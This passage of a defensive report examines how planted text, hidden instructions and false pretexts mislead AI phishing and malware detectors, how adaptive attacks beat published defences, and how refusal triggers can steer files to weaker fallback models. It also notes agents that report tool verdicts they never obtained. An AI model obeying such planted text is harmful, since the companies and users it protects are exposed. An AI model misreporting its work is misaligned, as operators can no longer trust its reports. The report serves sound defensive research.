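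Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Companies that share a model often use different prompts, thresholds and additional checks, which the attacker can't see. A gang could rehearse with several plausible prompts, but this would be less reliable than testing on the security product itself. The provider might also notice an account that submits hundreds of variations of a phishing page. It couldn't notice this with an open-weight model, because the gang can run the model on its own machines. A defender who switches to such a model to escape a provider's control therefore makes rehearsal easier to hide.

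Research on correlated errors gives some idea of how similarly detectors might fail. According to the theory summarised in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a weaker but still strong correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions. If ρ is the correlation, N forecasters are worth

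N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth only about 1.4.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

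That measure is of little use for detectors, because two detectors that both miss a phishing page necessarily give the same wrong answer. A defender needs to know whether they miss the same pages. Another of Kim and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring this. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited jobs, and the researchers calculated how each rating differed from a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual rating by the person would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

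In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they define independence and which models and questions they include. For example, two unrelated detectors might each miss 1% of easy phishing pages and 19% of hard ones. If half the pages are easy and half are hard, each detector misses 10% overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that 1% of pages will get past both. The actual figure is 1.8%, because the same pages are hard for both detectors. A raw correlation between two detectors' errors therefore does not prove that they share a flaw an attacker could exploit.

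These studies measured ordinary mistakes. Tests with attack text suggest that a message often works on several models but rarely on all of them. Friendly Fire worked unchanged on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Shai-Hulud file that stopped Claude did not stop ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and the planted commands in Shah's logs usually worked on Llama 3.3 but never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single message could therefore plausibly defeat many detectors built on the same model, but it is much less likely to defeat detectors built on every major model. The field reports from Talos, Sublime and Unit 42 contain no confirmed case of either.

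The provider of a hosted model can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. When Anthropic stopped its test string from forcing refusals, its customers did not have to change their own detectors. A company that runs an open-weight model has to find and install such a fix itself.

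## Defences against manipulated content

Koide and colleagues built a defence named InjectDefuser and tested it against the messages they had used to mislead phishing detectors. It changes the prompt, supplies reference material and checks the model's answer. Because this doesn't require retraining the model, companies can use InjectDefuser with a hosted model whose internals they can't access.

### What InjectDefuser does with a page

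Suppose a detector receives an imitation of Microsoft's login page at security-training.qzxkvwjd.com. A comment in the page's code claims that a university runs the site for teaching. InjectDefuser handles the page as follows.

1. It puts the HTML between two boundary markers that contain a long random identifier. The attacker can write a fake end marker into the page but can't guess the identifier, so the fake won't match the real one.
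2. It splits the address into labelled parts. The model can then see that "security-training" is only a subdomain, which the site's owner can choose freely, and that the registered domain is qzxkvwjd.com.
3. It warns the model, in the system message, that everything between the markers is untrusted. The model must ignore any orders there, including orders to change its role or the format of its answer. It must also ignore claims that the page exists for research, education or a demonstration.
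4. It searches the page's title and some of its metadata for a brand name, looks up that brand's real domains in a list and adds them to the prompt. The model can now compare qzxkvwjd.com with Microsoft's actual domains.
5. It checks that the model's answer has the required fields and types of value. It repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

The brand lookup relies on the page's title and metadata, which the attacker writes. If the title is "Sign in" and the brand appears only in the logo, the lookup may find nothing, and the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Someone also has to keep the list current. Koide and colleagues treat the lookup as optional.

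InjectDefuser tries to stop pretexting with its warning about research and education, which covers a page's claims as well as its instructions. A detector given this warning may also disregard the notice on a genuine phishing exercise. Koide and colleagues measured false positives on ordinary websites, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

### Results on four models

InjectDefuser lowered the attack success rate on the constructed pages for every model, but only GPT-5 became hard to mislead.

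| Test of InjectDefuser | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 2,000 constructed pages | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Attack success, 200 addresses | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, 225 pages from real sites | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| False positives, 250 harmless sites | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| False positives with the minimal prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

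GPT-5 failed on only five of the 2,000 constructed pages, compared with almost 40% under the minimal prompt. Its false positive rate stayed about the same, which matters because a useless detector that flagged every page would also have an attack success rate of zero. Gemma 3 flagged a quarter of the harmless sites as phishing, so some of its improvement on malicious pages probably came from flagging more pages of every kind.

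InjectDefuser did not always outperform the detailed prompt. When the message was only in the address, Grok 4 Fast failed on 8.0% of samples with InjectDefuser and 2.0% with the detailed prompt.

On the pages from real phishing sites, GPT-5's failure rate rose to 8.9%, or 20 pages. The choice of messages doesn't seem to explain the increase. Each real site received three messages in three positions. If these nine combinations came from the main experiment, they covered 90 of the constructed pages. Even if all five of GPT-5's failures were among those 90, its failure rate on them would have been 5.6%. Real phishing sites may look less suspicious than a copied login page on a domain of random letters. The 8.9% is therefore the better guide to what a company could expect, although it comes from only 25 sites.

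Koide and colleagues tested the parts of InjectDefuser together, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

### A million pages a day

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 pages a day. Of these, 10,000 are phishing pages, and 1,000 of the phishing pages contain an injection. The following table applies the laboratory rates to this hypothetical traffic. It assumes that the detector catches all 9,000 phishing pages without an injection, as the models did with the unaltered test pages. A "miss" is any injected page that the model does not label as phishing, including when it refuses to answer or gives an unreadable answer.

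| Model and prompt | Misses, at the constructed-page rate | Misses, at the real-site rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 399 | 520 | 15,840 | 38% |
| GPT-5, InjectDefuser | 3 | 89 | 11,880 | 46% |
| Gemma 3, minimal | 647 | 671 | 64,350 | 13% |
| Gemma 3, InjectDefuser | 367 | 204 | 249,480 | 4% |

InjectDefuser is worth using with GPT-5. It prevents about 400 misses a day, and its extra instructions cost about $720 per million pages at the price Koide and colleagues give. The drop in false alarms is not meaningful, because the two rates differ by only one website out of 250. With three false positives in a sample that small, the true number of false alarms could plausibly be between about 2,500 and 34,000 a day.

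InjectDefuser would make Gemma 3 a worse phishing detector in practice. It catches 280 to 467 more phishing pages but raises 185,130 more false alarms, or roughly 400 to 660 for each additional page caught. A security team could not review that many, and the company would probably soon switch the detector off.

The example also assumes far more injections than anyone has observed. Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear case of text aimed at an LLM detector. If only ten of the 10,000 phishing pages carried an injection, GPT-5 would miss about four fewer pages a day with InjectDefuser.

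### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All of these results come from fixed messages. InjectDefuser has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, who sees how the defended system responds, revises the message and tries again.

The fixed test may also have favoured the defence. InjectDefuser's warning names research, education and demonstration pretexts, which cover three of the five used in the test (university research, a training site and a security company's demonstration). A real attacker would choose a pretext that the warning doesn't mention. GPT-5 seemed to generalise beyond the named pretexts, since the 160 pages presented as an authorised attack exercise or a web developer's test caused at most five failures. It is less clear how well it would resist a pretext that an attacker had revised many times.

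Similar defences have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. They used automated methods that repeatedly refined a message, and a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

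Spotlighting, one of the 12 defences, is similar to InjectDefuser's boundary markers. It marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. InjectDefuser's random identifier makes the markers harder to forge, but an attacker may not need to forge them. A message that succeeded against another prompt-based defence posed as a routine requirement that the model had to meet before doing the user's task. Such a message can persuade the model while staying inside the markers.

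Filters that scan text for injections before or after the model handles it did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

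Adaptive attacks had lower success rates in other tests but still often got past defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they beat all eight defences more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model and found an average success rate of 21.7% for the best fixed attacks and 41.8% for the best adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

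*PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its filter kept the attack success rate low against an automated attacker that revised its templates after seeing the results. But a low success rate against such an attacker can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that an existing attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own method succeeded in 6 within 25 queries.

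*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked each answer before it reached the user.

This success doesn't carry over to detectors. Software can search an answer for a known secret, but a wrong "not phishing" verdict looks exactly like a correct one. InjectDefuser's format check can catch an answer that isn't a true-or-false value, but it can't catch a wrong value from a model that has been misled by false content.

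Most of these tests concern agents or secrets rather than phishing verdicts, and they gave the attackers a lot of feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search used the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking. A company can slow such an attacker by withholding scores and explanations from outsiders, but the attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

### Deleting text before the model reads it

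A defender can also delete text that visitors can't see, so that the model never reads it. Comments and metadata are easy to find because they have fixed places in the code, but hidden elements take more work. The prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reads the styles that a browser computes for each element and looks mainly for transparent or tiny text. It does not yet compare the colour of text with its background, so nearly invisible grey text on a grey page could get through.

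*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a check that also looks for poor contrast, clipped text and text covered by other elements. The researchers loaded each page in a browser and waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish. This delay is acceptable in a survey of the web, but few people would wait that long for a page to open.

For program files, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) proposes searching the readable text for imitations of system markers and withholding any matches from the model. It compares this to filtering input against SQL injection, but programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries rather than filtering. An attacker can evade a filter that looks for one pattern by using another.

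Deletion also removes evidence of fraud, including the hidden message, which may be the clearest sign that somebody is trying to deceive the detector. It does not protect against a false statement in a visible footer.

Comments in code help a model identify what a program is supposed to do, so removing them all can make it worse at finding flaws. A selective filter removes only claims that the visible code can't confirm. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested defences for four vulnerability detectors against an attacker who kept revising false comments. Warnings did little for most detectors, an isolated first reading of the code helped some, and the selective filter helped most. However, the filter's test was easier because the attacker did not revise comments to get past it.

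### Comparing the code with the rendered page

A defender can find hidden text by comparing the text in a document's code with the text that appears on the screen, without having to list every way to hide text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for web pages and PDF files. The tool first searches each block of text for phrases that resemble instructions to an LLM. When it finds one, it takes a picture of the part of the page where the block should appear and runs text recognition on it. Words in the code but not in the picture must be hidden. The tool raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are hidden.

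The method doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text. It caught all the hidden prompts in 26 test documents, including text in a malicious font whose letters were all blank. Its false positive rate was about 0.092%, or roughly one document in 1,100. Murray measured this rate on papers from a machine-learning conference. Commercial web pages would probably produce more false alarms because they have pop-ups and folded menus.

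Text recognition can detect text that a person would never notice. Murray's software could read almost-white letters on a white background, so the tool first blurs low-contrast areas to imitate human eyesight.

The tool's standard list of phrases includes demands to give a positive review and to ignore earlier instructions. A sentence stating that a website belongs to a training course resembles neither. A defender could add such sentences to the list, but would then have to decide how to handle sentences that are true. The tool also looks only for text that is in the code but missing from the displayed page, so it can't detect an attacker's words that exist only as pixels in an image.

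### Separating reading from deciding

InjectDefuser uses one model both to read the page and to judge it. A company can instead split these jobs between a model and ordinary software. The model reads the page and reports a few facts, such as the brand and whether the page requests a password. The software, which never sees the page, then decides whether to block it. On the imitation Microsoft page, the model would report Microsoft's name and a password request, and the software would block the page because the domain doesn't belong to Microsoft. The story about the university would have no effect unless it changed one of the reported facts.

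In Koide and colleagues' small screenshot test, planted text sometimes made models deny that a login page requested credentials, or made them name an organisation that doesn't exist. The software could apply a fixed rule that treats any unknown brand asking for a password as suspicious, but this would flag many small companies. Fixed rules also lose the flexible judgement that made LLMs attractive. For example, a rule about passwords misses cryptocurrency frauds that never ask for one.

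The same idea applies to malware, where the software can indicate to the model which claims in a file it has verified. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed why this might be necessary in a different paper, *ALIBI*. They took 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified as malicious and added text presenting each as part of a legitimate security product. The text gave innocent explanations for suspicious functions, such as recording the screen. Gemini then classified 30 of the 35 as harmless.

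A warning that text in the file could come from an attacker helped, but not enough. In a second run, Gemini called 29 of the 35 altered programs harmless without the warning and 15 (42.9%) with it. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called an altered program harmless, though they rated many only "suspicious". Some of those lower ratings may have been unrelated to the attack, because the researchers had chosen the programs based on Gemini's original verdicts.

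Choi and colleagues recommend checking a file's claims outside the model. Windows programs can carry a digital signature, which ordinary software can verify. If a file claims to come from a well-known security company, the software can mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before the model sees it. This would have exposed the false identities in their experiment, but the researchers did not build or test the full system. It would also leave many claims in honest programs from small developers unverified, since not all small developers sign their work.

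### Adding conventional detectors

Most commercial products already combine an LLM with older methods. How much this protects against an attacker depends on how the product combines their results. Suppose an LLM and an older detector each flag 1.2% of harmless pages, and their errors are independent. If either one can block a page, an attacker has to fool both, but they produce about 23,600 false alarms on the 990,000 harmless pages in the earlier example. Requiring both to agree reduces the false alarms to about 140, but the attacker then needs to fool only one of them.

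The detectors' errors may not be independent, because an edit that weakens one can also weaken a very different one. Choi and colleagues also tested their altered programs on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, and it no longer detected 10 of the 39 it had detected before. Defender does not process the story about a security product, so the added material apparently changed the file features it relies on.

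*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that defenders should add signals that work in different ways, especially ones that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where the content came from. This is more promising than combining several models that all read the same text, because a false story in an email can't change the age of the sender's domain or the sender's history with the company. In the phishing email with fake browser data that Scholten and Filar describe, the planted paragraph couldn't change the fact that the sender had never written to the target company before.

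These signals can flag honest businesses, since every business has a new domain at some point and writes to each customer for the first time. They can also miss attackers who break into an established company's account and benefit from its reputation, as the attackers did in that campaign.

### Planted text as a sign of attack

An attempt to influence the detector can itself be evidence that content is malicious. Sublime's product listed the hidden paragraph as one of its reasons for flagging that email. In small pilot tests, Choi and colleagues noticed that the model treated it as a sign of disguise when the details of a false identity contradicted each other or the file was padded with repeated legal text.

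A detector that uses this signal has to recognise planted text reliably. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, usually taken from a real website. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, found about 97% of the injections but wrongly flagged 13.8–15.1% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of the clean pages but seems to have missed about a fifth of the injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25–30% of the pages.

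The researchers also trained a small model for this one task. It was much cheaper to run and wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages, depending on whether it read the HTML or a simplified version. It had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

Even the lowest of these false-positive rates is too high for automatic blocking. At 1.35%, the small model would flag about 13,400 harmless pages in the earlier example while finding about 980 of the 1,000 injected phishing pages. The signal becomes useful when combined with other evidence. A page that hides an instruction, asks for a Microsoft password and has no connection to Microsoft is almost certainly an attack.

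It also makes sense to look for injections in a separate step, because Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection when doing another task. Like other defences, this one is weaker against injections that have been revised. Injections that worked on only a few percent of tasks when the researchers copied them unchanged reached an average success rate of 78.79% against AI agents after revision, and 95.41% in the worst case.

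### Is planted text always detectable?

Fetterman is more optimistic, arguing that text aimed at an AI "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". If he is right, attackers cannot hide such text from a filter without also hiding it from the model.

When a model analyses malware, software usually extracts readable text from the file and passes it to the model, so a defender can search that text for planted instructions. Searching is less reliable for web pages, because a model that examines screenshots can read words that exist only as pixels and don't appear in the HTML. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that attackers can put instructions in audio, encoded text or pictures made of keyboard characters. A defender can recover much of this material with text recognition and decoding, but this takes time and works only for the formats the defender thought to check.

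Pretexts are a more serious problem for the claim, because a filter cannot tell from a pretext's text whether it is true. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini classified none of the 35 malicious programs as harmless when they contained explicit commands, but it classified 30 as harmless when they contained equally readable false product descriptions. A filter that blocked such descriptions could also block genuine security products, which might contain similar ones.

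*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that current defences mostly look for instructions. One defence places its own instruction next to the scanned text and raises an alarm if the text stops the model from following it. A false claim that contains no instruction would not set off this alarm. The paper also notes that false claims don't always work, and cites Thornton's test, in which planted comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

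Checking for hidden text doesn't fully solve the problem of fake phishing-exercise notices either. Hiding a notice is suspicious, but the organiser of a genuine exercise also has a reason to do it, since a visible notice would spoil the exercise. To tell a real notice from a copied one, the detector needs something the attacker can't copy, such as a list of the exercise domains that the company's security team has registered.

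## Defences against data exposure and provider dependence

A provider may log an employee's mail, refuse a file or go offline. InjectDefuser and the other defences against planted text don't address these risks, but a company can reduce them by sending less data, negotiating stricter terms, using protected hardware or running the model itself. The table applies each of these measures to the email with the payroll reset link.

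| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before sending | Names, account numbers and the secret part of the link | Details the filter misses, and anything the model needs to judge the email |
| Zero-retention contract | Mail the provider has finished processing | Mail passing through a router, and data in features the contract doesn't cover |
| Hardware-protected computation | Mail in the server's memory, even from the provider's staff | Mail that a flaw in the chip or its software lets out |
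| Model on the user's device | The whole email, unless the software sends doubtful cases elsewhere | The user, if a model small enough for the device misses the attack |
| Open-weight model on the company's machines | The whole email, and the detector's availability | The server, which the company has to secure |

Redaction, zero retention and protected hardware leave the company dependent on the provider, which can change or withdraw the model. Running a model locally removes that dependence, but only helps if the model is good enough at detecting attacks.

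### Sending less of each item

Redaction software runs on the company's own systems and replaces sensitive details with placeholders. In the payroll email, it could keep the link's domain, which the detector needs, and replace the secret code after it. Simple patterns can find codes and card numbers, but not a sentence about someone's illness. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a redaction model that uses context to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details.

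OpenAI reports that the filter has better precision than leading products, but recall matters more for privacy because any personal details the filter misses leave the company. If a company's mail contains 100,000 personal details a day and the filter finds 99% of them, 1,000 still reach the provider.

Sending less data can also improve detection. In *MalTotal* (2026), LLMs missed the fewest malicious samples when they received only the short pieces of code relevant to the suspicious behaviour, missing 2.0% of the JavaScript samples and none of the Python ones. But another program has to select those pieces, and an attacker can try to make it select the wrong ones.

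Web pages may be harder to shorten safely. In *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025) gave local models at most 5% or at most 50% of each page's HTML, and concluded that 5% was enough. But when the amount of HTML changed, their most accurate model gave a different answer, or none, in at least one run on 11 of the 40 pages in that trial.

### Contracts, keys and protected hardware

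A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't cover every feature of a provider's service, so a company has to check each feature its detector uses. For example, if a company with ZDR submits its overnight mail to OpenAI as one batch, OpenAI stores that data until someone deletes it. If the detector passes text to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews another option, in which OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys. Automated systems can still search the content for misuse, but OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

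Customer-held keys protect stored copies, but a model normally has to process readable text. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the text during this step. The processor keeps data encrypted in the server's memory and decrypts it only inside the protected hardware, so an administrator who inspects the memory can't read it. The processor also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, so the customer's software can check this before sending any data. Confidential computing doesn't stop the approved software from logging the mail, and it doesn't hide the size or timing of the traffic.

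### Small models on phishing pages

Goldenits and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped six that too often failed to answer in the required format. The other nine classified 1,000 pages, half of them phishing, using each page's address and at most 5% of its HTML. The table shows five of these nine models. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

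| Model | Phishing pages caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 17% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90.9% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0% | 86% |
| Dolphin 3 8B | 50.6% | 5% |

Llama did best overall, with 88.7% accuracy, but it makes far too many errors to block pages on its own. In the earlier example of 990,000 harmless pages a day, it would raise about 172,000 false alarms. GPT-5 flagged under 2% of harmless sites in Koide and colleagues' test, though it also received screenshots and judged different sites.

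A company could still use such a model as a first filter and send only the pages it flags to a hosted model. About 82% of the pages would stay in-house, but the 5% of phishing pages that Llama missed would never reach the stronger model. Goldenits and colleagues used their models without extra training. Newer local models, or models trained specifically to detect phishing, might do better.

They estimate that buying a graphics processor for €27,000 to €39,000 becomes cheaper than paying for GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo after 160,000 to 900,000 pages. But they also calculate that 2,400 analyses would cost €31 with GPT-4o and €109 with GPT-4 Turbo. At those rates, the processor would pay for itself later, after roughly 600,000 to 3 million pages, not counting electricity and staff. Llama took 7.7 seconds per page, so a processor checking one page at a time could handle about 11,000 pages a day and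 would break even in two to nine months. Checking a million pages a day would take about 90 processors.

### Small models on malware

Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) provide the best recent evidence on malware in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*. They described the structure, behaviour and code of Windows programs in text, then gave these descriptions to small models that return a probability instead of a written answer.

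When asked directly whether a file was malware, the researchers' main 8-billion-parameter model caught only 8.8% of the malware at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives. The researchers then asked it 32 narrower questions, such as whether the program injects code into another process, and combined the answers with a classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the file. This system caught 93.5% of the malware and flagged 1.45% of harmless files.

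The language model explains only part of this result. A simple statistical model given the main facts about each file, without a language model, caught 88.2% of the malware with 1.9% false positives. On older malware from a different collection, the simple model caught 66.5% and the full system only 54.8%. A company that trains a local detector should therefore test it on malware from its own network before relying on it.

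The full system also runs on a laptop, at about one second per file, but the model has to be compressed to fit. In a test with the trained classifier but without the 32 questions, the uncompressed model caught 90.3% of the malware on a workstation. A compressed copy caught 60.4% on the workstation and 52.2% on the laptop. The compressed model still ranked files by risk almost as well, but its scores had shifted down, so more malware fell below the old threshold. Setting a new threshold for each compressed copy should restore much of the lost detection.

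### Four arrangements for a security team

Cisco Talos proposed four ways for security teams to avoid depending on a provider's guardrails in August 2026.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private hosting of a chosen model | The team controls the model and its guardrails | Expensive processors that can take months to obtain, and specialists to run them |
| Rented infrastructure for a chosen model | No hardware to maintain and no added refusals | Scarce dedicated capacity; shared capacity can bring back refusals and data-sharing concerns |
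| A gateway that sends refused requests to a fallback model | The strongest hosted models for most work, and an answer when they refuse | Two systems to maintain, and extra work to make both models read a prompt the same way |
| A model shared across a sector | Members split the bill and set the rules | Members have to agree on those rules, and all need the model at once during a sector-wide attack |

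Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. A July 2026 comparison in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) supports this. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on a general index of ability, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Cisco has an interest in the question because it sells security products and publishes open-weight security models. Its latest model has 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. In Basciano and colleagues' test, an earlier Cisco model caught 64% of the malware using the 32 questions, compared with 36% for a general model of the same size, but it raised more false alarms.

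Rented infrastructure doesn't guarantee a stable model, since most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected affected open-weight models on other companies' servers.

The gateway looks like the cheapest way to avoid refusals, but it lets an attacker influence which model judges a file. By adding text that triggers a refusal, an attacker can send the file to the fallback model, which will often be smaller and easier to mislead. The attacker can also include a false explanation for the file for that model to read. A refusal should therefore raise the file's risk score, and a "benign" verdict from the fallback shouldn't be enough to release it.

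Organisations still need to limit what a model can do if it never refuses requests. Cisco Talos recommends putting these limits in the organisation's own software, where the security team can suspend a particular rule for an authorised investigation.

### What Talos's 66 settings show

Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model judged whether the same 80,054 log records from a simulated company network were real or synthetic. Four copies of the model, with roles such as threat hunter, each scored the logs from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic), and Talos averaged the scores. Talos planned five rounds for each combination and reported the median.

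| Model and reasoning effort | Median score | Time per round | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 33.7 minutes | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 81.50 | 11.9 minutes | $15.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 5.8 minutes | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 65.00 | 4.7 minutes | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 3.2 minutes | $0.39 |

The scores are weak evidence of how well a model would detect attacks. All of the logs were synthetic, so a model that labelled every dataset synthetic would have scored 100. The test also included no open-weight models, so it didn't measure how much a team would lose by switching to one.

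At 100 rounds a day, the top setting would cost about $5,500 and the cheapest in the table $39. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and Luna's score fell with every increase in effort. At its highest effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned badly formatted answers in 15 of 29 attempts, compared with none at low or medium effort.

Talos recommends discarding any setting if another matches or beats it on score, cost, time and consistency. A team can then set minimum standards and repeat the test on its own cases.

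Talos left Claude Fable out of the comparison because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though the account was enrolled in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals.

### Trusted-access programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces refusals for approved users. Its basic tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and two higher tiers cover authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

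Talos's result is weak evidence against this programme, because the relaxed safeguards may never have applied to its test. Anthropic's page indicates that before October 2026 the programme covered certain Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. It now covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, though Anthropic warns that some permitted work may still trigger refusals.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels. Blue covers malware analysis and incident response, and Red covers advanced security testing. Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, require Red. After approval, a team must still switch on the reduced refusals, or it will get ordinary refusals during an incident.

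Programmes that relax safeguards for verified analysts probably won't stop attackers from provoking refusals by putting requests for weapons instructions in their malware, as in Hades. Anthropic's programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, not those for biology and other fields, so a verified analyst's work could still be blocked.

The programmes also exclude many commercial detectors. OpenAI forbids companies from using Daybreak in products for customers and refers those that sell such products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product and doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model. A company that buys its email security from a vendor may therefore gain nothing from its own approval.

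Approval can increase data exposure and dependence on the provider. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention by default, with some exemptions, and can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that violates its policies. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, so a detector that still uses one will lose that access. OpenAI's terms require most customers to cover third parties' losses if anyone uses the customer's approved credentials in violation of the agreement, and the contract's usual limits on liability don't apply.

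Verified access is still worth having for a security team that uses these models, but it doesn't protect against an outage or a government order. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from WWT, a company that sells security consulting, advises organisations to apply for access before an incident and also to prepare a model they can run themselves.

### Detecting changes and rehearsing a failure

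A company can reduce unexpected changes by requesting a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, instead of a general name. But OpenAI's documentation lists several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, without dates. Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI will remove one of its cybersecurity models, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, on February 1, 2027, and any detector that still requests it will fail.

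Regression tests can catch changes that the version name doesn't reveal. The company runs the same known samples through the detector every day and compares the results. In the earlier example, an update lowered every email's risk score by eight points. A test set of 100 phishing emails would then show about 29 misses instead of 9. A set of 1,000 harmless emails would barely show the change, because expected false alarms would fall from one to nearly zero. Recording the scores as well as the verdicts would reveal the shift sooner.

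The test set should also contain samples with planted text, because an update can weaken a model's resistance to that text without changing its accuracy on ordinary samples. For agents, the test has to cover actions as well as answers. Elastic, which sells security software, stages a realistic intrusion and records every tool that each model uses. It warns that a model can report a VirusTotal verdict without contacting VirusTotal.

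Talos advises teams to measure how often their models refuse. The overall rate can be low even when the model refuses many malicious files. If 1% of files are malicious and the model refuses half of those, they add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, so teams should track refusals separately for known malicious samples. A sudden rise could come from a stricter guardrail or from an attacker who has begun planting text in files to trigger refusals. Inspecting the refused files will usually show which.

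Hugging Face recommends having a vetted local model ready before an incident, because its own investigators needed one when hosted models refused their requests. A team can rehearse the switch by cutting off the main model and checking that the fallback returns usable verdicts. The fallback needs its own detection threshold, and it may behave differently just after starting. Goldenits and colleagues discarded first-run results because some local models gave one answer on the first run and another on every later run.

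A rehearsal should also include a very long file. Ollama, the popular program that Goldenits and colleagues used to run their models, automatically truncates prompts that exceed the model's limit, which attackers can exploit by flooding the model with junk text.

### Does a local model resist manipulation less well?

In Koide and colleagues' test, GPT-5 resisted planted text better than the two open-weight models did, and using InjectDefuser widened the gap. Newer tests suggest that a model's age and size affect its resistance at least as much as whether its parameters are public.

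Small, older models are poor at resisting attacks delivered through documents. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), such attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 55.8% on the hosted model GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, also hosted.

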